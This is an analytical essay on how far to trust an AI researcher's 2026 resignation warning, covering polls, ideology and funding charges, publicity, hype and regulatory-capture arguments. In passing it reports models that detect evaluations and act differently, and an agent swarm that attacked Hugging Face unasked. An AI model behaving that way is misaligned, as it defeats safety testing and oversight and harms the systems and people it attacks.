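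Distrust can also fade. Participants in Hovland and Weiss (1951) discounted material from untrustworthy sources when they first read it, but over time they stopped connecting the material with its source. A listener who dismissed Coxon in September might therefore remember his warning but forget the reason for dismissing it. Critics could slow this forgetting by repeating their accusations, as people do on social media.

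### Polls about AI warnings

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47 per cent must have given both answers, so distrust of these leaders doesn't stop many people from fearing what they build. Someone who distrusts an executive might dismiss his warnings as hype or his reassurances as salesmanship, and the poll doesn't show which.

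Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September, within a week of Coxon's resignation. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. A single poll taken after the warnings can't show whether they changed anyone's mind. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that finished on 20 September. In that poll, 69 per cent had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 55 per cent thought slowing down would be good. The article mentions Coxon's resignation but gives no figures on whether people believed him.

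Some surveys include questions about motive, but these concern the companies. CBS News found that Americans see a range of reasons why AI companies encourage AI use, from making everyday tasks easier to replacing workers. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes a survey question on whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, but it combines the responses with answers to two other questions into one score for trust in the industry.

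Some people do seem to reward a company for acting against its interest. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* reports that respondents across party lines praised Anthropic for refusing to cooperate with the US government on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Some even counted the government's later blacklisting of Anthropic in the company's favour. These were answers to open-ended questions, so they show that some people reason this way but not how many.

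*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate of existential risk from AI and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20 per cent lowered it. The audience had chosen to come, and everyone heard the same speakers, so the survey can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of trust in the speakers. Nate Soares also co-wrote the book, which gives him an interest in the result.

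As of early October 2026, there appears to be no published poll or experiment on whether people believe employees who leave AI companies with a warning or take their warnings as hype. An experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could show everyone the same resignation letter and tell one group that its author gave up valuable shares, another that the author had long believed in AI risk, and a third nothing about the author.

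## The charge of ideology

Within a day of Coxon's resignation, critics were publishing details of his past that made his warning look predictable. Parker Thayer, an investigator at the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies how nonprofits get their money, posted a thread about Coxon's backers on 9 September. Goertzel followed on 15 September with an essay describing him as a "long-time AGI doomer" who had entered the industry with his mind made up. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most things a human mind can. At its strongest, the accusation has three steps:

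1. The speaker believed that AI could destroy humanity before taking the job.
2. Someone with that belief would have given the warning whatever they saw at the company.
3. The warning therefore contains no news from inside.

If a believer really would warn no matter what they saw, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change a listener's estimate of the danger.

David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, argued that Coxon had offered listeners nothing else to rely on. *Follow the Power*, an Amuse on X newsletter article defending Sacks, points out that when WIRED asked Coxon whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." He produced no memo, data or incident that the company had hidden. On this view, journalists treated a forecast as a disclosure.

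### Effective altruists and doomers

Effective altruism took shape about 15 years ago, and Goertzel explains how part of it came to focus on AI. Longtermists hold that most of the good anyone can do lies in the distant future, because trillions of people may live then. To them, preventing a catastrophe that would cut that future short matters more than almost anything else. Many think AI is the most likely cause of one, for two reasons that the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed. The first is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent system could have a harmful goal. The second is that a system pursuing almost any goal hard enough will try to acquire resources and remove obstacles, because both would help it. Goertzel, who wants to build AGI himself, calls this outlook "unpleasantly weird".

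Critics use the labels loosely. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, notes that the New York Post called effective altruism a "wacky cult", a White House memo accused it of preferring to save "shrimp over families", and Sacks described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher rules on AI. It is hard to say who belongs to the movement, because it has no leader or spokesperson and Dario Amodei, an important figure in its early days, now distances himself from it.

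In a profile that appeared in Hindustan Times, Coxon said he is "definitely a doomer" if the word means someone who thinks people will die unless they change what they are doing. He has also said he relates to the rationalists, an online community that prizes rigorous reasoning and overlaps with effective altruism, though he opposes the polyamory and veganism common among them. His critics call him an effective altruist mostly because of where he lived and who gave him money.

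### Coxon's past and his publicity

In his early twenties Coxon lived at Newspeak House, a residential college in London for people interested in technology and politics. Goertzel dates Coxon's fellowship there to 2021 and says the college has reportedly received money from two of the movement's main grant funds.

A year later, in 2022, Good Ventures gave Coxon $20,159 from a scholarship programme for people interested in the long-term future, according to the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose money is the largest source of funding for effective altruism. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Goertzel concedes that the records naming individual recipients no longer seem to be public and calls the exact figure "online gossip". The programme certainly existed, but outsiders would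 have trouble checking the award. Even Amuse on X grants that the fellowship and the scholarship "fit either story" about whether Coxon took the job in order to leave it.

Thayer also looked at who spread the thread. Townhall names three people from AI risk groups who reposted it within 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The fourteenth person to repost it was Max Nadeau of Coefficient Giving, which distributes Moskovitz's money. The *Wall Street Journal* had published its interview about 18 minutes before the thread appeared, so Coxon or someone acting for him must have briefed the paper in advance.

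Amuse on X also reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn donates, recommended $516,000 for Encode AI in 2025 and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. The article also lists $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute, but doesn't explain how the institute is connected to the AI Policy Network, where Wildeford works. It acknowledges that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone to post.

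The times of the posts and most of the grants are public, but the claim that a funder organised the publicity is an inference. Coxon says that he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. According to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), he told the *Washington Post* that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post, though he said he did this after posting. Friends in the chat could explain why the post spread quickly at first, without any help from a foundation. Professional AI-risk campaigners would also have wanted to share the news.

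Better evidence of organised help comes from Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics. It reported that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had worked with Coxon on media appearances, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Pirate Wires cited two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. That day, Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, and he replied, "Not at all."

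Coxon gave the *Washington Post* a narrower denial, saying he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. The email dates from the day after the thread, so it is consistent with that statement but hard to reconcile with what he told Fox. RedState adds that the firm had arranged interviews for Nate Soares in advance to coincide with Coxon's, which would mean that somebody there knew what was coming. Neither Coxon nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions. The *Post* wrote that people who called Coxon a plant had "little evidence", and the blogger Ann Althouse replied in *I’m real and these are my real beliefs* (2026) that little evidence is still some evidence.

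If Coxon misled Fox about his publicity, listeners have a reason to be more careful with claims that rest on his word alone. But a person can hire a publicist to announce a new discovery or a long-held belief, so the firm's involvement doesn't show that he would have warned of danger whatever he saw. The firm's clients don't share one ideology either. They have included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that AI could kill everyone, and Timnit Gebru, who thinks such talk is part of the problem.

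### Earlier versions of the charge

Critics had used effective altruism to explain a larger upheaval three years earlier. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the four directors who removed him, had ties to effective altruism. Many commentators described the dismissal as a coup by believers who wanted to stop a technology they feared. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

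This explanation doesn't fit the other two directors, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, nearly as well. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written the directors a memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and that much of his material came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal, and OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the findings attributed it to a loss of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The board's correspondence would help readers judge whether that is true, but her views on AI don't.

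Gebru, a computer scientist, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, attack the ideology from the left. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they group effective altruism and longtermism with five related movements and trace all seven to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the same ideas inspire both the people racing to build AGI and the people warning that it will kill everyone. On this view, Coxon and the companies he left share an ideology, and talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as the exploitation of workers. They also associate Goertzel, one of Coxon's leading critics, with cosmism, another of the seven movements, so he faces a version of the same charge.

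Rejecting a prediction about AI because of its roots in eugenics would be the genetic fallacy. Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on history, which is that engineers can test a system for safety only if somebody has specified what it is for, and nobody has done that for AGI. They therefore oppose the race to build it, as Coxon does, though they reject most of the beliefs his critics attribute to him.

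### Believing it before taking the job

Coxon's account supports the first step of the accusation better than the scholarship does. He read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, and it helped form his fear that AI could threaten human existence.

An early belief can still rest on evidence. Bostrom's book consists of arguments that anyone can read and criticise. Coxon also told the profile's interviewer that his "wow" moment came in 2020 with GPT-3, an OpenAI model which showed that training on more data made these systems more capable. All of this was public, so a listener who has already taken it into account should not count it again when Coxon repeats it, but should not hold it against him either.

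People who worry about AI also choose to work on it. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the movement, has for years advised young people to take jobs at the leading AI companies and change them from within, which Goertzel concedes "isn't a stupid idea". *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard*, an article in the conservative student magazine The Harvard Salient, describes an earlier stage, in which the movement pays recent graduates to recruit students on campus. According to Free Press Journal, Coxon says he moved to Anthropic because it had a better reputation for safety.

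Even if the danger is real, this recruitment means that many of the insiders who warned about it would have believed in it before they arrived. An insider's earlier belief is therefore weak evidence that the danger is imaginary. The recruitment also weakens an argument on Coxon's side. If Anthropic attracts people who already fear AI, the amount of fear among its staff reflects its hiring as much as its models.

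### Warning whatever he saw

Coxon's years at OpenAI are the best evidence against the claim that he would have warned regardless. Hindustan Times reports that he was not especially vocal about safety there, and his former colleague Will DePue described him as a "normal researcher". A friend tried to persuade him to leave pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, but he stayed. He noticed when Kokotajlo and others left OpenAI's safety team, but he assumed governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary.

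So Coxon had the belief and the opportunity for about three years without sounding an alarm. Goertzel suspects that Coxon timed his resignation for maximum effect. Coxon may have done so, but if a critic treats both his silence and his warning as signs of ideology, no behaviour could count against the charge. Goertzel would need independent evidence that Coxon had been waiting, such as messages in which Coxon discussed it.

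Some people with the background that supposedly produced the warning have stayed at Anthropic. Logan Graham went to parties on the roof of Newspeak House and now leads Anthropic's work on testing models for threats to national security. Avital Balwit, Amodei's chief of staff, once visited the building too. Coxon told WIRED that Anthropic was not yet cutting corners. This counts a little in his favour, because someone who wanted to alarm people at any cost would probably not have said it.

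Coxon may have changed his mind because of developments the public also knew about, rather than something he saw at work. He had watched AI improve at mathematics much faster than he expected, and he cited the recent incidents in which models broke into outside systems. His warning could therefore be an honest response to new evidence and still contain little that outsiders didn't know. In that case, the accusation's conclusion would be partly right even though its second step is wrong.

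### Facts that a belief can't explain away

Some of what Coxon said did come from his work. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he told Axios that models now recognise when someone is testing them and take that into account in their answers, and that this had become routine in his job. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every safety check and still be dangerous in use.

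His beliefs might explain why he mentioned this and not something more reassuring, or why he found it so ominous, but not why a model would behave that way. A fire inspector who took the job because fires terrify her may overestimate the chance of one, but her fear doesn't affect whether the exit she reports is blocked. AI developers have described the same behaviour in published safety reports, which makes Coxon's account credible but also means it revealed little new.

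The charge does more damage to Coxon's forecast of catastrophe, because the forecast depends heavily on how likely one thinks a very capable system is to have harmful goals, and Bostrom's readers were debating that question before Coxon had a job in AI.

### Ten warnings or one

Ideology is a more serious problem when many people give the same warning. Suppose ten employees at a company each issue a warning, and each had a 50 per cent chance of doing so if the danger were real and a 25 per cent chance if it were not. Each warning then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the ten decide independently, the ratios multiply to 1,024, which is enough to raise a listener's estimate of the danger from 10 per cent to about 99 per cent. If nine of them only repeat the first, the combined ratio stays at 2 and the estimate rises only to 18 per cent.

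Most groups fall in between. Suppose that, once the first employee has warned, each of the others has a 50 per cent chance of following automatically and otherwise decides alone. Each will then warn with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 if the danger is real and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 if it is not. The ratio for each follower is 0.75 / 0.625 = 1.2. The ratios for nine followers multiply to about 5.2, and multiplying by the first warning's ratio of 2 gives about 10.

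| Chance that each of the other nine follows the first | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of danger, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | about 99% |
| 50% | about 10 | about 53% |
| 80% | about 3.3 | about 27% |
| 100% | 2 | about 18% |

With a 50 per cent chance of following, ten warnings are worth only a little more than three independent ones. Reading the same books or working in the same offices has a similar effect, even if people don't deliberately copy each other, because one mistake in the books can mislead all their readers.

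Several of the people who backed Coxon are close to him or to one another. Joe Benton is his old Olympiad teammate. Evan Hubinger used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, and he and Samuel Marks are colleagues at Anthropic. A listener should treat their forecasts of catastrophe as closer to one opinion than to four. These ties don't weaken their reports of what Anthropic's staff believe, which they know first-hand.

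The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* applies this suspicion to "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter from July. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, and the student newspaper traces both to effective altruism. Some of the links are substantial, such as Encode AI's funding from Tallinn's fund, but others are weak, such as an account on the movement's online forum and a donation to a political committee that Anthropic also supports. More importantly, the links concern the organisers. They are a good reason not to treat some 1,300 signatures as 1,300 separate judgements, but they don't show how many signers had reached the same view on their own.

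### Warners from outside the network

A few independent warnings can be stronger evidence than many warnings from people who follow one another. Three independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise a listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 10 per cent to 47 per cent. Ten warnings would raise it only to 27 per cent if each person after the first had an 80 per cent chance of following the first.

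Geoffrey Hinton is a good candidate for an insider who reached his concerns independently. He had worked on neural networks for decades before he began to worry about losing control of them, and he said in 2023 that he had changed his mind after seeing what recent models could do. No student group recruited him to the field. But he has since spent years talking with people who share his fears, so his later statements are less independent than his first ones.

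Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came to the company from theoretical computer science. *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, a report by the Polish radio station RMF24, describes a blog post he published two days before Coxon's thread. He feared that nobody was prepared for the consequences of continued rapid growth in machine intelligence, warned that the "thought" processes of advanced models were getting harder to examine, and called for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention. He can't have been following Coxon. But he had signed the July letter, and he works at a company where people have discussed these dangers since its founding, so he is only partly independent.

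The 2022 survey by AI Impacts covered a wider group: researchers who had published at major machine-learning conferences, most of whom had no particular connection with AI safety. Their typical estimate of 5 per cent was lower than Hubinger's and set no time limit. Only about one in six of the researchers contacted replied, and worried ones may have been more willing to answer. Even so, the survey suggests that concern extends well beyond effective altruists but tends to be milder outside their circle.

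### Paid opponents

The same questions apply to people who attack the warnings. Build American AI is a nonprofit with close ties to Leading the Future, a political committee that spends against candidates who favour regulating AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given the committee $25 million. OpenAI says he gave the money in a personal capacity and that the company has funded neither group, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*.

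Taylor Lorenz found in a WIRED investigation, quoted by Obsolete, that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's message that China's progress in AI is a threat. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes an earlier phase, in which influencers praised American AI in posts about family routines and productivity. Some influencers labelled these posts as adverts without making clear who was paying.

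The campaign may also have invented an opponent. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston connect the political committee to an X account called "Doomers are dumb" and to "Jonathan Doomer", the account it argued with. "Jonathan Doomer" claimed to have quit his job to warn people about AI. The two accounts began posting about AI on the same day.

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, reports that companies or groups had probably paid more than 80 influencers to promote articles on X, including attacks on "AI doomers". The payments appear to have gone through the marketing firm Urban Legend, which declined to comment. One post was marked as an advert and mentioned Build American AI by name. Some campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, who advises a political group linked to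 Sacks and had disputed how long Coxon worked at Anthropic.

An influencer who is paid to promote a claim will usually do so whether or not it is true, so the post is almost no evidence for the claim, and 80 such posts show only what the client wanted people to read. Grants to AI-risk groups weaken the evidence less, because funders can pick people who already hold a view without telling them what to write. These payments don't change what Schachtel's photograph of Coxon shows. None of this reporting shows that anyone paid Thayer or Goertzel.

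The people investigating these campaigns also have a side. Tyler Johnston works for the Midas Project, a watchdog that publishes Model Republic. The Harvard Salient traces the project's founders to Harvard's effective altruism group, and says that OpenAI has accused the project of being a front for Elon Musk. Readers can check the project's claims about the influencers, though, because Model Republic has published its data and anyone can follow the links in the posts.

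## The charge of hype and competitive advantage

The charge of ideology grants that the speaker means what they say. Critics who suspect a commercial interest think that somebody is making money from the alarm. When Amodei proposed in June 2026 that the government should be able to block dangerous AI models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of locking in its own dominance or of using frightening scenarios as a marketing ploy. Those are separate accusations, and people often run them together with a third:

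- Advertising: the warning tells customers and investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful.
- Regulatory advantage: the warning persuades governments to adopt rules that burden smaller rivals more than the company that asked for them.
- Service to a competitor: the warning damages the company it is about, and somebody else benefits.

The three charges don't fit together well. If Coxon's thread was a free advertisement for Anthropic, it was a poor way for a rival to attack the company. Regulatory advantage also depends on governments acting, while advertising can work even if they do nothing.

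### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay called *You're Doing It Wrong*. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Meta, defined it in a 2023 post as work that magnifies the imagined dangers of a technology and feeds on its advocates' hype. A company claims that its product can do something astonishing, and a critic believes the claim and calls the product a menace. The audience then hears two apparent opponents agree that the product works.

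Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, cites an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. In this example, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg tells investors that his company is developing technology amazingly good at making people buy things, which Doctorow calls a "mind-control ray", and anyone who warns that Meta controls minds is repeating the sales pitch. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* extends the idea to AI, joking that people call a technology ruinous "when they're selling something".

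Vinsel was writing about critics who take a company's claims on trust. Coxon had trained the models himself, so he didn't have to rely on the company's claims to know what they could do, though he might have absorbed his colleagues' enthusiasm as well as their fears. Criti-hype is also a charge about capability, which outsiders can partly check. Vinsel and Funk, in *Blinded by the Hype*, advise readers to ignore the news and look at how the market judges a technology. Anthropic's products are useful by that test. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, up 1,300 per cent. Sales of a coding assistant show that customers find it worth paying for, but they aren't evidence that its successors could kill anyone.

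The best evidence for the advertising claim is Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview, a model it announced in 2026 but at first withheld from the public. Anthropic said the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the consequences could be severe, so the same announcement both warned about the model and promoted it. Alberto notes in *How Anthropic Courted Trump* that the company then displayed Mythos's test scores with every later release. The capability may still have been real, in which case Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the model as well as a commercial reason to talk about it.

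The claim that talk of extinction helps sell AI doesn't fit well with how other companies behave. If it were true, most people who sell AI would talk about extinction. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that he was not at all worried. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In November 2023, when he had a popular product to sell, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct.

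### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle published his theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists in the American South campaigned for laws to close liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Their moral argument gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same laws because they made money from having no competition while the shops were shut.

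Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI startups, applied the theory to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. The bootleggers are executives who would earn more if regulation protected a few approved companies from startups and open-source models, which anyone can download and run. He suspected that people who take salaries or grants to spread alarm are bootleggers too, and thought the bootleggers usually get what they want.

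Sunday closing laws could enrich bootleggers whether or not drinking was harmful, so the theory can't show that the Baptists are wrong. Andreessen needed a separate argument for that, which was that AI is not alive and has no goals of its own, so it will not decide to kill anyone.

He later said that Biden administration officials had told him at meetings in Washington that AI would be a matter of "two or three big companies working closely with the government". According to PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026), they also told him not to fund AI startups. If he remembers accurately, some officials wanted what his bootleggers want. His account doesn't show that any company had asked them for it, and he invests in the startups that would have lost.

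Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Amodei is both the preacher and the bootlegger. The Italian newspaper accuses him of what economists call raising rivals' costs. Suppose a new rule costs every AI developer $50 million a year. At the rate it was growing in early 2026, Anthropic would earn that much in little more than half a day. A startup with $25 million in annual revenue would have to close, so Anthropic could gain from the rule even though it would also have to pay.

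The newspaper adds that American companies and other groups spent $5.3 billion on federal lobbying in 2025 and says they clearly were not paying for fewer rules. The total can't show that, because it includes money spent to block rules. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

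### Sacks's accusation

Sacks made a version of the charge before Coxon joined Anthropic. On the *All-In* podcast in May 2025, he said that mass unemployment and losing control of superintelligence were "legitimate things to worry about", but that Anthropic was exaggerating them beyond the evidence and had "an agenda". In October, when he was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts. In regulatory capture, established firms shape rules to their own advantage.

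Sacks was reacting to an essay about optimism and "appropriate fear" by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. According to MEXC's *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks*, Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said was harming startups. Amodei had publicly opposed a Republican plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, although Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states* notes that he preferred a national transparency standard.

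Amodei replied that Anthropic works with tens of thousands of startups and that harming them would make no sense. This addresses only the startups that build products on Claude, which are Anthropic's customers. Startups that train their own models compete with Anthropic, and a rule could hurt them without hurting its customers.

The rules Anthropic has asked for are better evidence of its intentions than either man's account. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, says Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to reduce the burden on smaller companies that are not building the most advanced models. Anthropic's June 2026 framework sets thresholds meant to limit the duties to developers whose models could cause a catastrophe, so the $25 million startup in the example would probably pay nothing. Developers above the thresholds would publish risk reports at least every six months and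 hire an independent evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

However, thresholds don't protect a company that is about to catch up. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would still stop newcomers from growing into rivals, and that open-source models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic's business. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares such rules to an approval process that a drug company designs to be so expensive that cheap generic copies never reach the market. Legislators can judge whether the comparison holds by examining where the thresholds are and who could afford to cross them, without settling whether Amodei is sincere.

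His record on timing can support either side. He asked the US Senate for mandatory testing and auditing in 2023, which counts against the charge, because Anthropic was only two years old and rules that protected established companies would have helped OpenAI at least as much. But he now writes that slowing AI development "made little sense" in 2023, and he came to favour it once Anthropic was in the lead. He says the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about making stronger ones safe. That explanation is plausible, but it would also suit a company protecting its lead.

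### Cheap talk

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from what economists now call cheap talk, meaning statements that cost nothing to make and that the listener can't check. A simple version of their model, with invented numbers, goes like this:

1. A company knows how dangerous its AI is on a scale from 0 to 100. The public doesn't know and considers every level equally likely.
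2. The public wants its reaction to match the danger. The company profits a little from alarm, so it wants a reaction 10 points stronger than the danger deserves.
3. If people believed exact figures, a company that knew the danger was 40 would report 50. People would expect this and subtract 10, so the company would add more, and no exact figure would be believable.
4. A vague message can still be believable. Suppose people take "low" to mean between 0 and 30 and "high" to mean between 30 and 100, and react at the midpoint, 15 or 65. A company that knows the danger is 20 wants a reaction of 30. That is nearer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully says "low". If the danger is 40, it wants 50 and truthfully says "high".

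The more the company profits from alarm, the less the public can learn from its warning. If the company wants a reaction 20 points too strong, "low" covers only dangers from 0 to 10. At 25 points the "low" range disappears, so the company says "high" whatever it knows, and the public learns nothing. If the company and the public wanted the same reaction, the company could report the precise figure and people could believe it.

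The result reverses for a company that profits from calm. If it wants a reaction 10 points weaker than the danger deserves, it says "high" only when the danger is above 70, and listeners should react at 85 instead of 65. So the same warning deserves more alarm from a company that loses by giving it. Much of the dispute about Amodei is over whether Anthropic gains more from alarm or from calm. A dangerous product can bring lawsuits, frightened customers and regulation, which would give the company a reason to play down the danger. But Amodei himself describes a reward for caution in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became more interested in that practice when they heard why they had lost a candidate.

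The model applies only while talk is free and nobody can check it. Investigators could examine the attack on Hugging Face, and a company that holds back a product loses sales. The three commercial explanations also make predictions that people can compare with what companies did:

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Companies warn most when they need customers or investors | Warnings continue after the sale, or frighten buyers away |
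| Regulatory advantage | A company asks for rules that cost its rivals more | It accepts limits that its rivals don't face |
| Service to a competitor | A rival pays, directs or rewards the person who warns | The rival loses as much as the target |

### Amodei's essay and the antitrust waiver

On 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon's thread, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that critics cite most often. It gives two reasons for slowing down. AI is increasingly helping to build its own successors, which speeds up progress, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Il Foglio complains that he doesn't explain how he reached this forecast.

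He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek a worldwide agreement. Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own and asked governments to require its competitors to match it. In a footnote, he suggested that coordination might need "waivers of antitrust restrictions".

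Antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors because companies that agree to produce less can charge more. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, explains that a pact to slow development could count as an agreement to limit output. If a court decided that limiting output was the pact's only purpose, it would treat the pact as illegal without considering any benefit to safety. Sharing safety information is less risky. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that several experts thought existing law allowed companies to share information about cybersecurity, and that OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety.

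A company would need an antitrust waiver whether it sincerely wanted everyone to slow down or wanted to form a cartel, so the request alone is almost no evidence of its motive. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was more suspicious because Amodei was asking for new regulations at the same time. "All of my alarm bells go off," he said. His concern about the remedy is reasonable, because the regulations and the waiver together could keep newcomers out. But a frightened executive would also want both if he thought that slowing down on his own would only give the lead to somebody less careful.

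Sacks proposed a different test in a post of 13 September, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, arguing that they had such a large lead that they could do so without permission, and that lawsuits and customers' demand for reliable models gave them good business reasons to. If they refused, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". But he told the companies to agree not to build superintelligence while rejecting the waiver that might make such an agreement legal. Slowing down also can't be strong evidence of sincerity if it is good business anyway.

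Anthropic has since done some of what he asked. Amodei said in November that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, a statement that Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes in an otherwise scathing column. Six weeks is a real disadvantage when competitors release new models every few months. But the pause is short, and outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for when pretraining would otherwise have started.

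Anthropic accepted a loss in February 2026, when it refused the government's terms for military work and OpenAI took the business. A company hoping to write its own rules would normally avoid a fight with the government that would enforce them. In *The whole thing was a scam*, Marcus calls the outcome unfair, though he thinks Amodei "often overhypes things".

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, separates the warning from the remedy. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he doesn't want the leading company to help decide how fast AI is developed. Someone can accept everything Amodei says about the danger and still reject his plan. The charge of regulatory capture is strongest against the plan, because a rule's effects depend on what it requires, regardless of who proposed it or why.

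### Shares and flotations

AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that stocks slipped on the morning of 14 September, the first trading day after the essay. Slower development could reduce demand for advanced chips and for materials to build data centres. Investors apparently took the essay as a sign of lower spending rather than of an impressive product, which is weak evidence against the claim that such warnings are advertising. But Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares that day, so the fall is better evidence about their suppliers' prospects than about their own. The fall is also consistent with the charge that Anthropic seeks an advantage through regulation, since a slowdown could protect its lead while chipmakers lost orders.

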